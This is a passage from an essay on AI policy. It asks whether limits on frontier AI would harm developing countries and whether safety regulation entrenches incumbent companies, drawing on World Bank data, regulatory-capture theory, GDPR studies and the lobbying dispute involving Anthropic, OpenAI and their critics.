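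These results depend on the assumptions that growth stays steady, everyone obeys the limit, and the follower can buy the chips it needs unless controls prevent it. The calculation also treats the follower's progress as independent of the leader's, which is doubtful. Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and sometimes train on the output of their models, so slowing the leader would probably slow the follower somewhat. The one-sided slowdown would then help the latecomer less than the table suggests.

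A follower country can evidently do better in AI than its share of the computing hardware would predict. The United States hosted nearly three in four of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Yet Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited by the Global Times, put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7 per cent. That figure predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and similar test scores can hide a larger difference in hard practical work.

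The example also omits the cost of compliance. If every developer above some threshold had to pay 2 million dollars for safety tests, that would be 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company with a billion dollars in revenue, but 40 per cent for one with 5 million. The United Nations University's worry about safe products that cannot be shown to be safe is therefore reasonable. But a developer that can afford one of the world's largest training runs can usually afford to have it tested, so the worry applies to a frontier rule only if the threshold is low enough to include small firms.

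Governments can also set limits by country. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, describes a rule that the United States issued in January 2025, shortly before Joe Biden left office. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but exempted eighteen close allies, none of them African. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, but it shows how a limit can hurt latecomers without restricting anyone's training runs. The American government had a security reason, and according to the essay, African states are poorly equipped to guard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. But a country could not gain an exemption simply by improving its safeguards. For an excluded country, such a rule fits List's charge much better than a cap on everyone would.

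### What latecomers would lose

China and Ghana are both behind the United States in AI, but they would lose very different things if they fell further behind. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) excludes China from the Global South. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai also divides the rest, and places India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in a "sovereignty-shaping" group and most members of the African Union in a group that puts development first.

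China trains models near the frontier and lets others download many of them. The Global Times quotes JPMorgan analysts as saying that some Chinese open-weight models released in the summer of 2026 came close to the American frontier and cost much less to run. China can lose export sales and perhaps military strength if it falls behind. It also has good reason not to depend on American suppliers, since the United States already restricts what they may sell it. The ladder argument's third premise, that the lost progress matters, is therefore easy to accept for China. But whether a limit would set China back depends on the kind of limit, since China would gain ground under a common cap and lose it under tighter chip controls.

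Most other countries are not competing to build frontier AI. The largest American technology companies plan to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which the World Bank notes is more than Argentina produces in a year. The Bank concludes that building frontier models is not a realistic goal for most developing countries in the near future. Grigorian (2026) reaches a similar view in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank that works on poverty. He argues that high public debt leaves many governments little room for AI industrial policy, and that they often measure its full budgetary cost poorly. He thinks these countries can still benefit by making it easier for businesses to use AI productively.

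A cap on the largest training runs thus forbids something that most poor countries weren't going to do. They can instead use models that others have built and adapt them to local needs. Two examples from the World Bank don't need a model anywhere near the frontier. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they gained nearly a full extra year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars each. Nuru, a phone app that can work without an internet connection, identified diseased crop leaves better than agricultural extension officers did.

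The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) makes the same point about jobs. In low- and middle-income countries, generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of existing jobs, against 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. It could make people more productive in another 16.2 per cent, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. These figures describe which jobs the technology suits. Actual gains also depend on whether people have electricity, an internet connection and the skills to use AI.

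Many limits on frontier AI would not hold latecomer countries back, because better frontier models would not remove obstacles such as the lack of electricity in schools. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools have no regular electricity, 68 per cent have no consistent internet access, and 89 per cent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones on current trends, and it attributes about two-thirds of the difference to lower adoption. Even its most optimistic scenario adds only 0.8 percentage points to yearly potential growth in developing countries during the 2020s, against 2.4 points in advanced economies.

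Imported models also fail in ways that more compute may not fix. One medical tool recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it had learned its norms from patients in rich countries. Another, which screened photographs of diabetic patients' eyes, rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took because the clinics' lighting differed from the lighting in its training data. In such cases, local data would help more than a larger model trained on the same foreign data.

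African developers have trouble even with models that are free to download. Brookings reports a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning work. Only 1 per cent had their own graphics processors, the chips that most AI work needs, and 4 per cent paid to use them over the internet. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online services with usage limits. According to the essay, an African safety researcher said his requests for access to models met with scepticism. So a safety rule that narrows access to models can shut out people who want to study the models' dangers.

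An August 2026 article in the Global Times gives surprising support to the view that poor countries would lose little from a cap. It welcomed the World Bank's findings and said that developing economies should not have to chase high-end technical standards they can't afford. It also argued that useful AI leaves the laboratory and solves local problems cheaply. If so, a pause in laboratory research would do limited harm to a farmer in Kenya. The newspaper can consistently object to the American slowdown on China's behalf, but it would need a further argument to claim that the slowdown hurts the poor.

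One such argument is that if the frontier advances more slowly, cheap models that match it will probably arrive later too. At the end of 2022, it cost about 20 dollars to process a million tokens with a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. Two years later it cost 7 cents, according to the World Bank. In the worked example, an increase in compute that takes two years when compute grows fivefold a year takes about 4.6 years when it grows twofold a year. Rich countries would wait as well, but the delay may hurt the poor more, because a patient in London who can't consult a better model can usually see a doctor, while a patient in a district without doctors can't.

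This argument holds for capabilities that poor countries lack and could use. It doesn't apply to what current models can do, because a slowdown would leave those models available and people could keep making them cheaper. A slowdown would therefore hurt poor countries most if it delayed a model that could do something valuable on a basic phone that no current model can do.

Another argument is that a limit that stopped Chinese developers from publishing cheap, open models would hurt Kenya and Brazil as well as China. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after its release. It suggests that "good enough" and cheaper Chinese models may become the usual choice in much of the Global South. The Global Times reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads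 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the spring of 2026. The supply of open models may shrink even without such a limit. The World Bank notes that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, partly because companies may find it more profitable to keep them closed.

Limits on frontier AI could also cause a long-term loss like the one in the cotton mills. The World Bank advises countries to adopt AI first, then adapt it, and only later advance the technology itself. Malaysia spent decades assembling and testing chips before a Malaysian company launched an advanced AI chip of its own design in 2025. In Africa, the company Lelapa AI has trained a language model, InkubaLM, from scratch in five African languages. If a rule blocked this kind of work, a country might lose skills that no foreign model could replace. But training a small language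 model takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a frontier model, so a high compute threshold would allow nearly all of this learning, though a low threshold or a shortage of chips might block more of it.

Finally, developing countries, a group in which the World Bank includes China and Mexico, supply about half of the world's exports of the goods used to build AI systems. A slowdown that cut orders for servers would eliminate jobs in Malaysia and Viet Nam, regardless of its effect on their access to models. A factory owner in Penang could fairly complain about losing customers, but not that the rule denied Malaysia something the leaders had done themselves.

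### Whether AI removes the ladder by itself

South Korea began its climb by exporting goods made with cheap labour. AI Frontiers illustrates the advantage with round numbers. If a garment worker earns 3 dollars a day in a poor country and 150 in the United States, the poor country can sell clothes abroad despite shipping costs and some inefficiency. The work also teaches skills that spread to other firms, as they did among the French cotton mills. Several African governments hoped to skip the factories and sell services online. Kenya, for example, wants a million new jobs in five years from call centres, data labelling and similar work.

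AI could undercut both plans. If a program can answer calls at almost no cost, low wages are no longer an advantage. Automated factories also cost more to build, which favours countries that already have capital. So advanced AI might stop poor countries from developing through exports however it is regulated, and they would then have reason to welcome a slowdown.

The evidence so far is mixed. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in work that AI can easily replace. But some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, though that growth may have other causes. The Bank's warning is mainly about later years. Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations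 in weak growth era* reports that the Bank fears AI could eventually eliminate many of the middle-class jobs that let people move up.

Two economic writers who assume AI will become very powerful are more pessimistic about exports. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, thinks the labour-intensive export model "probably stops working". Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, first warns that his views are worth very little, then calls growth through exported services dead. He adds that it was always overrated, because people generalised from India and, to a lesser extent, the Philippines.

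Their alternative is more awkward for defenders of a slowdown. Both expect poor countries to grow by acquiring machines with AI built in, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. The new ladder would then be the freedom to buy or make those machines. A common limit on the largest training runs would preserve that freedom, though better machines would arrive later. Export bans on robots, or on the chips inside them, would take it away, and the poorest countries would suffer most because they could not easily build their own.

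A slowdown would also be too short for latecomers to industrialise as Korea did. Korea took decades to move from textiles to electronics. An extra year or two would help Kenya train some workers and wire more schools, which is worth having, but the country could not repeat Korea's rise before automation arrived. In countries whose call centres are already losing work to AI, a slowdown would come too late to stop the models responsible, since nobody proposes to withdraw them.

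### Who would suffer most if AI went wrong

A latecomer that gives up some progress may get protection in return. Abungu and colleagues argue that poorer countries need this protection more than rich ones, because many already have weak state institutions and recurring wars, and rely on exports that automation threatens. They note more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in Africa in 2017 alone. A technology that made weapons cheaper or helped a ruler watch his opponents would do more damage in such places than in a stable democracy. Abungu and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that people lose control of an advanced system, with deaths on a vast scale. That harm would reach countries that had no part in building the system.

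Most of this is a forecast. The conflict figures show an existing danger that AI could worsen, but not how much worse AI would make it. Cybercrime is a more concrete case. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) reports that a 2022 ransomware attack, in which criminals locked computer systems and demanded payment, hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's yearly output. That is three times the 0.8 percentage points that the World Bank's most optimistic scenario adds to annual growth in developing countries, though the attack happened once and the extra growth would recur each year. The attackers didn't need advanced AI, but the attack shows how badly a small state can suffer from cybercrime, which gives such a state reason to fear models that let more people carry out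 attacks.

Wiaterek and colleagues also dispute the assumption that safety must slow development. They point to M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured people enough to use it. This is a good example of how reliability can help a product spread, but it has less bearing on limits on frontier AI. Kenyans trusted M-PESA because it kept their own money safe, and few of them will care how much compute a foreign company used to train a model.

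The World Bank leans towards light AI regulation for poorer countries, partly because they have few regulators to spare. It advises them to begin with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, and to add flexible rules where those fail. This advice concerns the use of AI within their own borders, and doesn't settle whether they should want the United States and China to test the most dangerous models before release. Such testing would protect a country like Costa Rica at little cost to its government.

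Countries that are more exposed to the danger have a reason to support limits that reduce it, but many restrictions on access would not. A ministry with weak computer defences would benefit from a rule that delayed the release of a powerful hacking model until its developers had tested and secured it. The ministry would be worse off if the United States then sold the tools to defend against such models only to close allies, because criminals would eventually find other models to attack it with.

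## How regulation can protect established companies

A rule that requires developers to test AI models with powerful hacking abilities before release might protect a ministry in Costa Rica from a cyberattack, but developers have to pay for the tests. If a large developer can afford them and a small one can't, the rule also protects the large one from a competitor. Economists studied this problem in airlines, trucking and oil long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

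### Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, challenged the common assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. He wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

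Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He argued that a cash subsidy would attract new firms, leaving less for the original ones, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out avoids this problem. In American interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers had fallen steadily while the freight they carried grew enormously, even though firms were filing more than 5,000 applications for new licences a year.

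Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses only a little. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost 5 billion dollars a year or more, and he thought an informed public would reject them in a direct vote. But voters choose representatives who decide on thousands of matters, and few people follow any one of these as closely as the oil refiners followed the quotas.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing business to trucks, mostly on short journeys. If the railways had influenced the limits, states where rail journeys were short should have had the strictest ones. Across 48 states, each additional 100 miles in the average rail journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected railways more openly. They allowed a truck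 to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, even though a truck does the same damage to a road in either case.

States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a legislature that cared only about the public would. Stigler's three factors (rail journeys, road quality and the number of trucks on farms) explained about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. So the evidence supports a mixture of motives better than capture alone.

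Many industries also fight new regulation, which is a problem for Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire it. A retrospective in ProMarket (2021) says that such cases are too numerous to ignore, and that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins or ends. Stigler acknowledged exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but said the same theory explained them. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any rule that hurts an industry can count as a victory for some other group. Another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman, holds the more moderate view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

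Stigler's work also shows that regulation can favour small companies over large ones. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Small companies have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they often have more influence in politics than they have in the market.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the American government in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some businesses did not want him to get rid of costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Politicians can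 help the bootleggers without mentioning them, because the Baptists provide a respectable argument for the laws.

This adds to Stigler's theory by explaining how a rule that benefits a few companies can be popular. Yandle made the prediction more definite in a 1999 article, quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), where he wrote that lasting social regulation "evolves when it is demanded by both of two distinctly different groups". A strict rule that survived for decades while every affected business opposed it would be evidence against this. So would a rule that both groups supported but that took the form most costly to the businesses.

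R Street, an American free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison fairly describes how a coalition might form, but it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule even if the rule costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how this can happen for a dominant company. If a rule raises competitors' costs, they will charge more or sell less, which lets the dominant company charge more too. It gains if its price rises by more than its cost per unit does, provided that it doesn't lose too many sales.

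Suppose that a large company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month for an AI assistant, and that serving each one costs $14. Its profit is $60 million a month. Its smaller competitors have costs of about $20 per subscriber, so they can't charge less. A new rule adds $1 per subscriber to the large company's costs and $3 to the competitors'. The competitors raise their price to $23, and the large company does the same. Its profit per subscriber rises from $6 to $8, so its total profit increases as long as it keeps more than 7.5 million subscribers.

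Companies might prefer this strategy to selling at a loss until a competitor goes bankrupt, because they don't have to lose money first. But the strategy depends on the price going up. If customers could switch to a free open-weight model, and this kept the price at $20.50, the large company's profit per subscriber would fall to $5.50 and it would have good reason to oppose the rule.

Salop and Scheffman's theory is easier to test than Stigler's. It predicts that a dominant company will support rules that raise prices and raise its competitors' costs more than its own, and oppose rules that don't. The theory can't explain why a company would support a rule that raises its own costs the most and doesn't raise prices.

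### Who pays a fixed cost

In the example, costs rise with each subscriber, but many safety duties cost about the same whatever the company's size. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend 10 million dollars a year on testing, reports and security. This is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in 20 billion dollars a year, and 10 per cent, a share 200 times as large, for one that takes in 100 million.

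The law could exempt companies with revenue below 500 million dollars, so that no company would pay more than 2 per cent of its revenue. Or it could replace the fixed duty with a levy that starts at zero and rises gradually with revenue. The last column of the table below shows a levy of 4 per cent of revenue above 500 million dollars, up to a maximum of 10 million.

| Yearly revenue | Same duty for all | Exemption below $500m | Gradual levy |
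|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| $499m | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| $501m | 2% | 2% | about 0.01% |
| $750m | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $20bn | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption protects the smallest companies, but it makes costs jump at the revenue threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more but owes $10 million in compliance costs. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million of revenue to recover that cost. Its owners might keep revenue just below the threshold or sell to a larger company that already pays for compliance, which would reduce the competition the exemption was meant to protect.

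A levy that rises gradually removes the sudden jump in costs at the regulatory threshold, but only if the government collects the money and pays for the tests. A developer that does its own testing must run a whole biological-weapons evaluation even if it has only just crossed the threshold. Under the levy, the government would have to cover part of the bill for medium-sized companies, which may be worthwhile if the tests are important.

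Comparing the duty with revenue can also exaggerate the burden. A laboratory that takes in 100 million dollars a year from customers may have raised 2 billion from investors and be spending most of it on training. The duty would then be 0.5 per cent of the money raised. Investors would dislike the expense but would be unlikely to abandon the company over it. A company with the same revenue and no rich backers would be in a much worse position.

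### Delay, uncertainty and other people's standards

A small company may lose more by waiting for approval than by spending money on compliance, although the spending is easier to count. Suppose a start-up has 60 million dollars in the bank, spends 5 million a month, and must wait six months for permission to release its first model. The wait uses up half its money while it has nothing to sell. An established company also loses something as its new model ages, but it can keep selling its old one and is unlikely to go bankrupt. Delay can be expensive even in an old industry. Stigler cites a study by Robert Gerwig, who found that federal reviews raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 per cent, because of administrative costs that included delay.

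Vague rules favour companies with good lawyers. If a law requires "reasonable" precautions, nobody knows quite what "reasonable" means until courts have decided some cases. A large company can defend itself in court and survive a fine, but a small one may not be able to take that risk. Customers may also avoid the small company to protect themselves. A hospital choosing between two equally good AI systems may buy the one from the famous company because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

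More detailed rules remove some of this uncertainty but create another problem, because somebody has to decide what they should contain. Yandle gives the example of Magna Carta, which required weavers throughout thirteenth-century England to make cloth to London's dimensions. London weavers could carry on as before, but weavers elsewhere who made cloth of a different size had to change.

A government with few AI engineers could repeat this by accident. It might ask the best-known companies how they test their models and write their sensible answer into law. Another developer may have a cheaper method that is just as good but doesn't satisfy the rule. Yandle explains such rules without assuming corruption. Regulators want to avoid mistakes and keep enforcement simple, so they tend to apply one procedure to everyone, even when it is an expensive way to reach the goal.

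A rule that sets the required result and lets companies choose the method would avoid much of this. Yandle describes American petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney. A target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution just as well at much lower cost. Such a rule is harder to write for AI, because nobody can measure how likely a model is to escape its developer's control as accurately as a chemist can measure emissions from a chimney.

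Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should write far fewer rules of either kind. He says that laws about a particular technology tend to lock in early designs and protect incumbents, and that judges can usually deal with new harms under general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence. This argument is good for defamation by a chatbot, since a court can order the company to compensate the victim, but much weaker for a catastrophe, because courts mostly act after the damage is done and no developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic.

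### What happened in other industries

The best-known evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, and companies that violate it can face large fines.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), they tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the law took effect. Within a week, websites had cut the number of suppliers they used for European visitors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook's gains in share accounted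 for most of the increase.

The moat argument predicts these changes, but by the end of 2018 the overall changes in the number of suppliers and in concentration had disappeared. They persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. The law was also meant to reduce the number of companies that handled people's data, so some of the initial fall in suppliers was a success, though it would have done little for privacy if the remaining data went to Google.

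In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors found larger losses among phone apps. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, they estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. The fall in new apps is more worrying. Many of the apps that left probably had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving their number prevents some future successes as well as failures.

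Janssen and her co-authors estimate that the law reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. That figure depends on an economic model of what people would have used and doesn't include the value of better privacy. Because the law applied to a whole market at once, its effects are also hard to separate from other changes in the app store during those years. Even so, the number of new apps fell by half, which is a serious reason to doubt that only fees matter.

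But small companies don't always bear the heaviest compliance burden. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated how much American businesses spent on staff who dealt with regulation between 2002 and 2014. They combined records of the jobs at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks each job involves. On average, compliance took 1.34 per cent of a company's wage bill. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones.

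Exemptions and lighter enforcement probably protect many small businesses, while very large ones can spread the work of complying over more employees. If so, a medium-sized company, like the one in the table that has just passed $500 million, gets neither advantage. The figures may still understate the harm to small companies, because they count wages but not delays. They also can't include people who decided against starting a business because of the rules.

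Drug approval and banking show more clearly how a rule can protect both the public and incumbents. Companies in the United States must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. Still, few people would want untested drugs on sale to help small drug companies. According to Conversable Economist, the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis led many smaller banks to close. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the rules can't explain the whole decline.

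### Rules that opened markets

Drug regulation also provides a good example of a government reducing a moat while keeping the safety rule. Until 1984, a company that wanted to sell a cheap copy of an approved drug often had to repeat expensive trials. Congress then passed the Hatch-Waxman Act, which let the company rely on the original trials if it showed that its copy contained the same active ingredient and acted in the same way in the body. Copies have since grown from about 19 per cent of American prescriptions to about 90 per cent.

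The American telephone network is another good example, because the incumbent made a safety argument. AT&T didn't allow customers to connect other companies' devices to its network, saying that they could damage it. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to telephone lines. The commission later set technical standards and let any manufacturer connect equipment that met them. Customers could then buy answering machines and modems from competing manufacturers, and the network kept working. If AT&T had retained the power to decide what was safe, it would have had a strong incentive to keep refusing other companies' devices.

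Regulation helped break AT&T's monopoly, but Yandle also credits microwave, computer and satellite technology, which made the old telephone system less valuable to protect. Still, the Carterfone case shows that a safety rule with published standards can let in competitors that a company's own safety policy would keep out.

### Why AI may be prone to capture

The frontier AI market would tend towards a few large companies even without regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that a leading model costs a great deal to train but very little to run for one more customer. A company with many customers can therefore spread the training cost among them. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. Vipra and Korinek disagree with that claim for the most advanced models, but expect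 fierce competition among models behind the frontier.

This makes it harder to say how much a safety rule protects incumbents. If a competitor can't raise several billion dollars to train a model, removing a safety requirement that costs $10 million won't help it. But the same requirement could matter a lot to a company behind the frontier, where the market is otherwise open. Concentration may even have some safety benefits, because companies that aren't racing each other have less reason to rush out a dangerous model. Vipra and Korinek accept this but warn that concentration may also lead to more regulatory capture.

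Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, thinks that the danger of capture in AI safety is enormous because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few companies hold much of the power. Officials who don't understand a technology need help from people who do, and most of those people work for the companies the officials regulate. High stakes make people reluctant to question a rule, because nobody wants to be seen opposing a measure against catastrophe. A few companies can also agree on what they want from a government much more easily than thousands can.

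Metcalf also notes that 62 to 79 per cent of people in surveys support AI regulation, so there are already many "Baptists" in Yandle's sense. He worries that captured rules would protect the leading companies, harm smaller developers and leave the public worse off. He calls for caution in how governments make rules as well as in which rules they make.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that companies would obtain weak regulation, none at all, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Companies' power to decide which problems governments discuss came up in 15 interviews, and their influence over academic research came up in ten. This small sample shows what some experts fear, but not how often companies succeed. Still, critics who oppose all AI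 rules because of the risk of capture may be asking for what some companies want.

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, funding for AI research that doesn't come from the companies, stronger transparency and ethics requirements, and more access to policymakers for outside groups. Metcalf reviews several proposals for preventing capture and finds them insufficient or poorly developed. This is a good reason not to rely on any one of them, but some would be useful even if they only partly worked. For example, a government with its own engineers could at least tell when a company was exaggerating how much a test had to cost.

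### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that private organisations should do much of the regulating. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones. It would then license private regulators and require each drone company to hire one. The regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving the result, and the government could punish any that failed. This differs from self-regulation because the companies would not set the goal or supervise themselves.

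The plan could weaken two of the ways regulation protects established companies. A small company could choose a regulator with a cheaper method rather than copy the market leader's. The government could also hire expertise through the market instead of relying on AI companies for it. Private regulators could pay engineers more than most public agencies do, which would help them compete with AI companies for the same people.

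But a company that chooses its own regulator may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they sold, and the agencies gave excellent ratings to bad investments. Clark and Hadfield discuss this failure and that of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the aviation authority let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. They find more encouraging examples in the private certification of medical devices and in Britain's system of approved regulators for legal services, and argue that careful design can reduce the danger of collusion.

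The danger seems especially great at the frontier, because there are so few customers. If five companies hire three private regulators, a regulator may depend on one company for half of its income or more, and would risk losing that income if it failed the company's new model. The government could assign regulators by lot and pay them from a common levy, but that would remove the competition for customers that was the plan's main attraction.

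Companies could also still try to influence which goal the government chooses. Both writers listed OpenAI as an affiliation in 2020, and Clark's affiliation in their later paper, *Regulatory Markets*, is Anthropic. The proposal to let companies choose their regulators therefore came from people with links to AI companies. That is a reason to check it carefully, as with the restaurant owner's fire extinguishers.

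## The charge against AI companies and their lobbying record

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a United States Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. His company, OpenAI, had released ChatGPT six months earlier and was the best-known AI developer in the world. Critics have since relied on the premise that incumbents seek safety rules, and his testimony is a strong example, though the moat argument works without that premise. His critics seldom mention that he also said the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects.

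In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to calls for AI regulation. He said the bootleggers were AI executives who wanted the government to protect a small cartel of approved suppliers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, later argued that rules aimed at the largest companies burden start-ups most. In October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source software. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulatory capture.

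These critics also had financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving away models that competed with those of the three men he named. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would exclude nearly everyone in this dispute.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, brought the charge into government policy at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is the right question, though the answer will differ from rule to rule.

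David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Donald Trump on AI until March 2026, aimed the charge at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks with approval. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was no evidence to justify the level of alarm. In October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a plan, backed by Amodei and Hassabis, for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Sacks said it would really be a government agency that approved models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

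Anthropic replies that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. Amodei has also said that start-ups are among its most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by hurting them. This is a good answer for start-ups that build apps on Claude, Anthropic's model, but a weaker one for those that want to compete with it, because a company that values start-ups as customers could still want fewer competitors.

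The DMV remark would matter even if Amodei's motives were perfect. Sacks predicts that AI models would wait years for approval, as new drugs and aircraft do. The length of the wait would depend on how many testers the agency had and whether it had to meet a deadline.

### The slowdown as a cartel

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks took a milder line than he had in August. Asianet Newsable reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier," and said they should slow down themselves if their unreleased models were truly dangerous, without asking for special regulatory treatment.

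Other critics suspected a cartel. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports concern across the political spectrum that an industry-led agreement would protect its members from competition. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit their output or keep prices high, and a joint limit on how fast products improve could hurt customers in a similar way. Such agreements are highly suspect under American antitrust law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

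He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Readers worried about safety will take this to mean that careful companies needn't fall behind reckless ones, while critics will see the benefit that any cartel offers its members. Both readings are correct, and a slowdown that put careful companies at a disadvantage would probably not last long.

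Michael Burry's theory that the warnings are sales talk is harder to test. He says companies about to sell shares need hype, and Anthropic was indeed about to sell shares. But when Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the focus on safety, Burry took that as hype too. If listing and declining to list both count in favour of the theory, neither is much evidence for it. Tom's Guide also points out that Anthropic was warning about catastrophic risks years before any listing.

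The prospectus is a better test of Burry's theory, which suggests that the danger should help to sell the shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". (An S-1 is the document that an American company files before listing.) Nearly a third of the 335 pages concern risks of all kinds, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading on the blog thezvi, found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down to sound as normal as possible. This is only weak evidence against Burry's theory, because lawyers write prospectuses to avoid lawsuits and a bold claim about the technology's power could invite one.

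### The charge from the left

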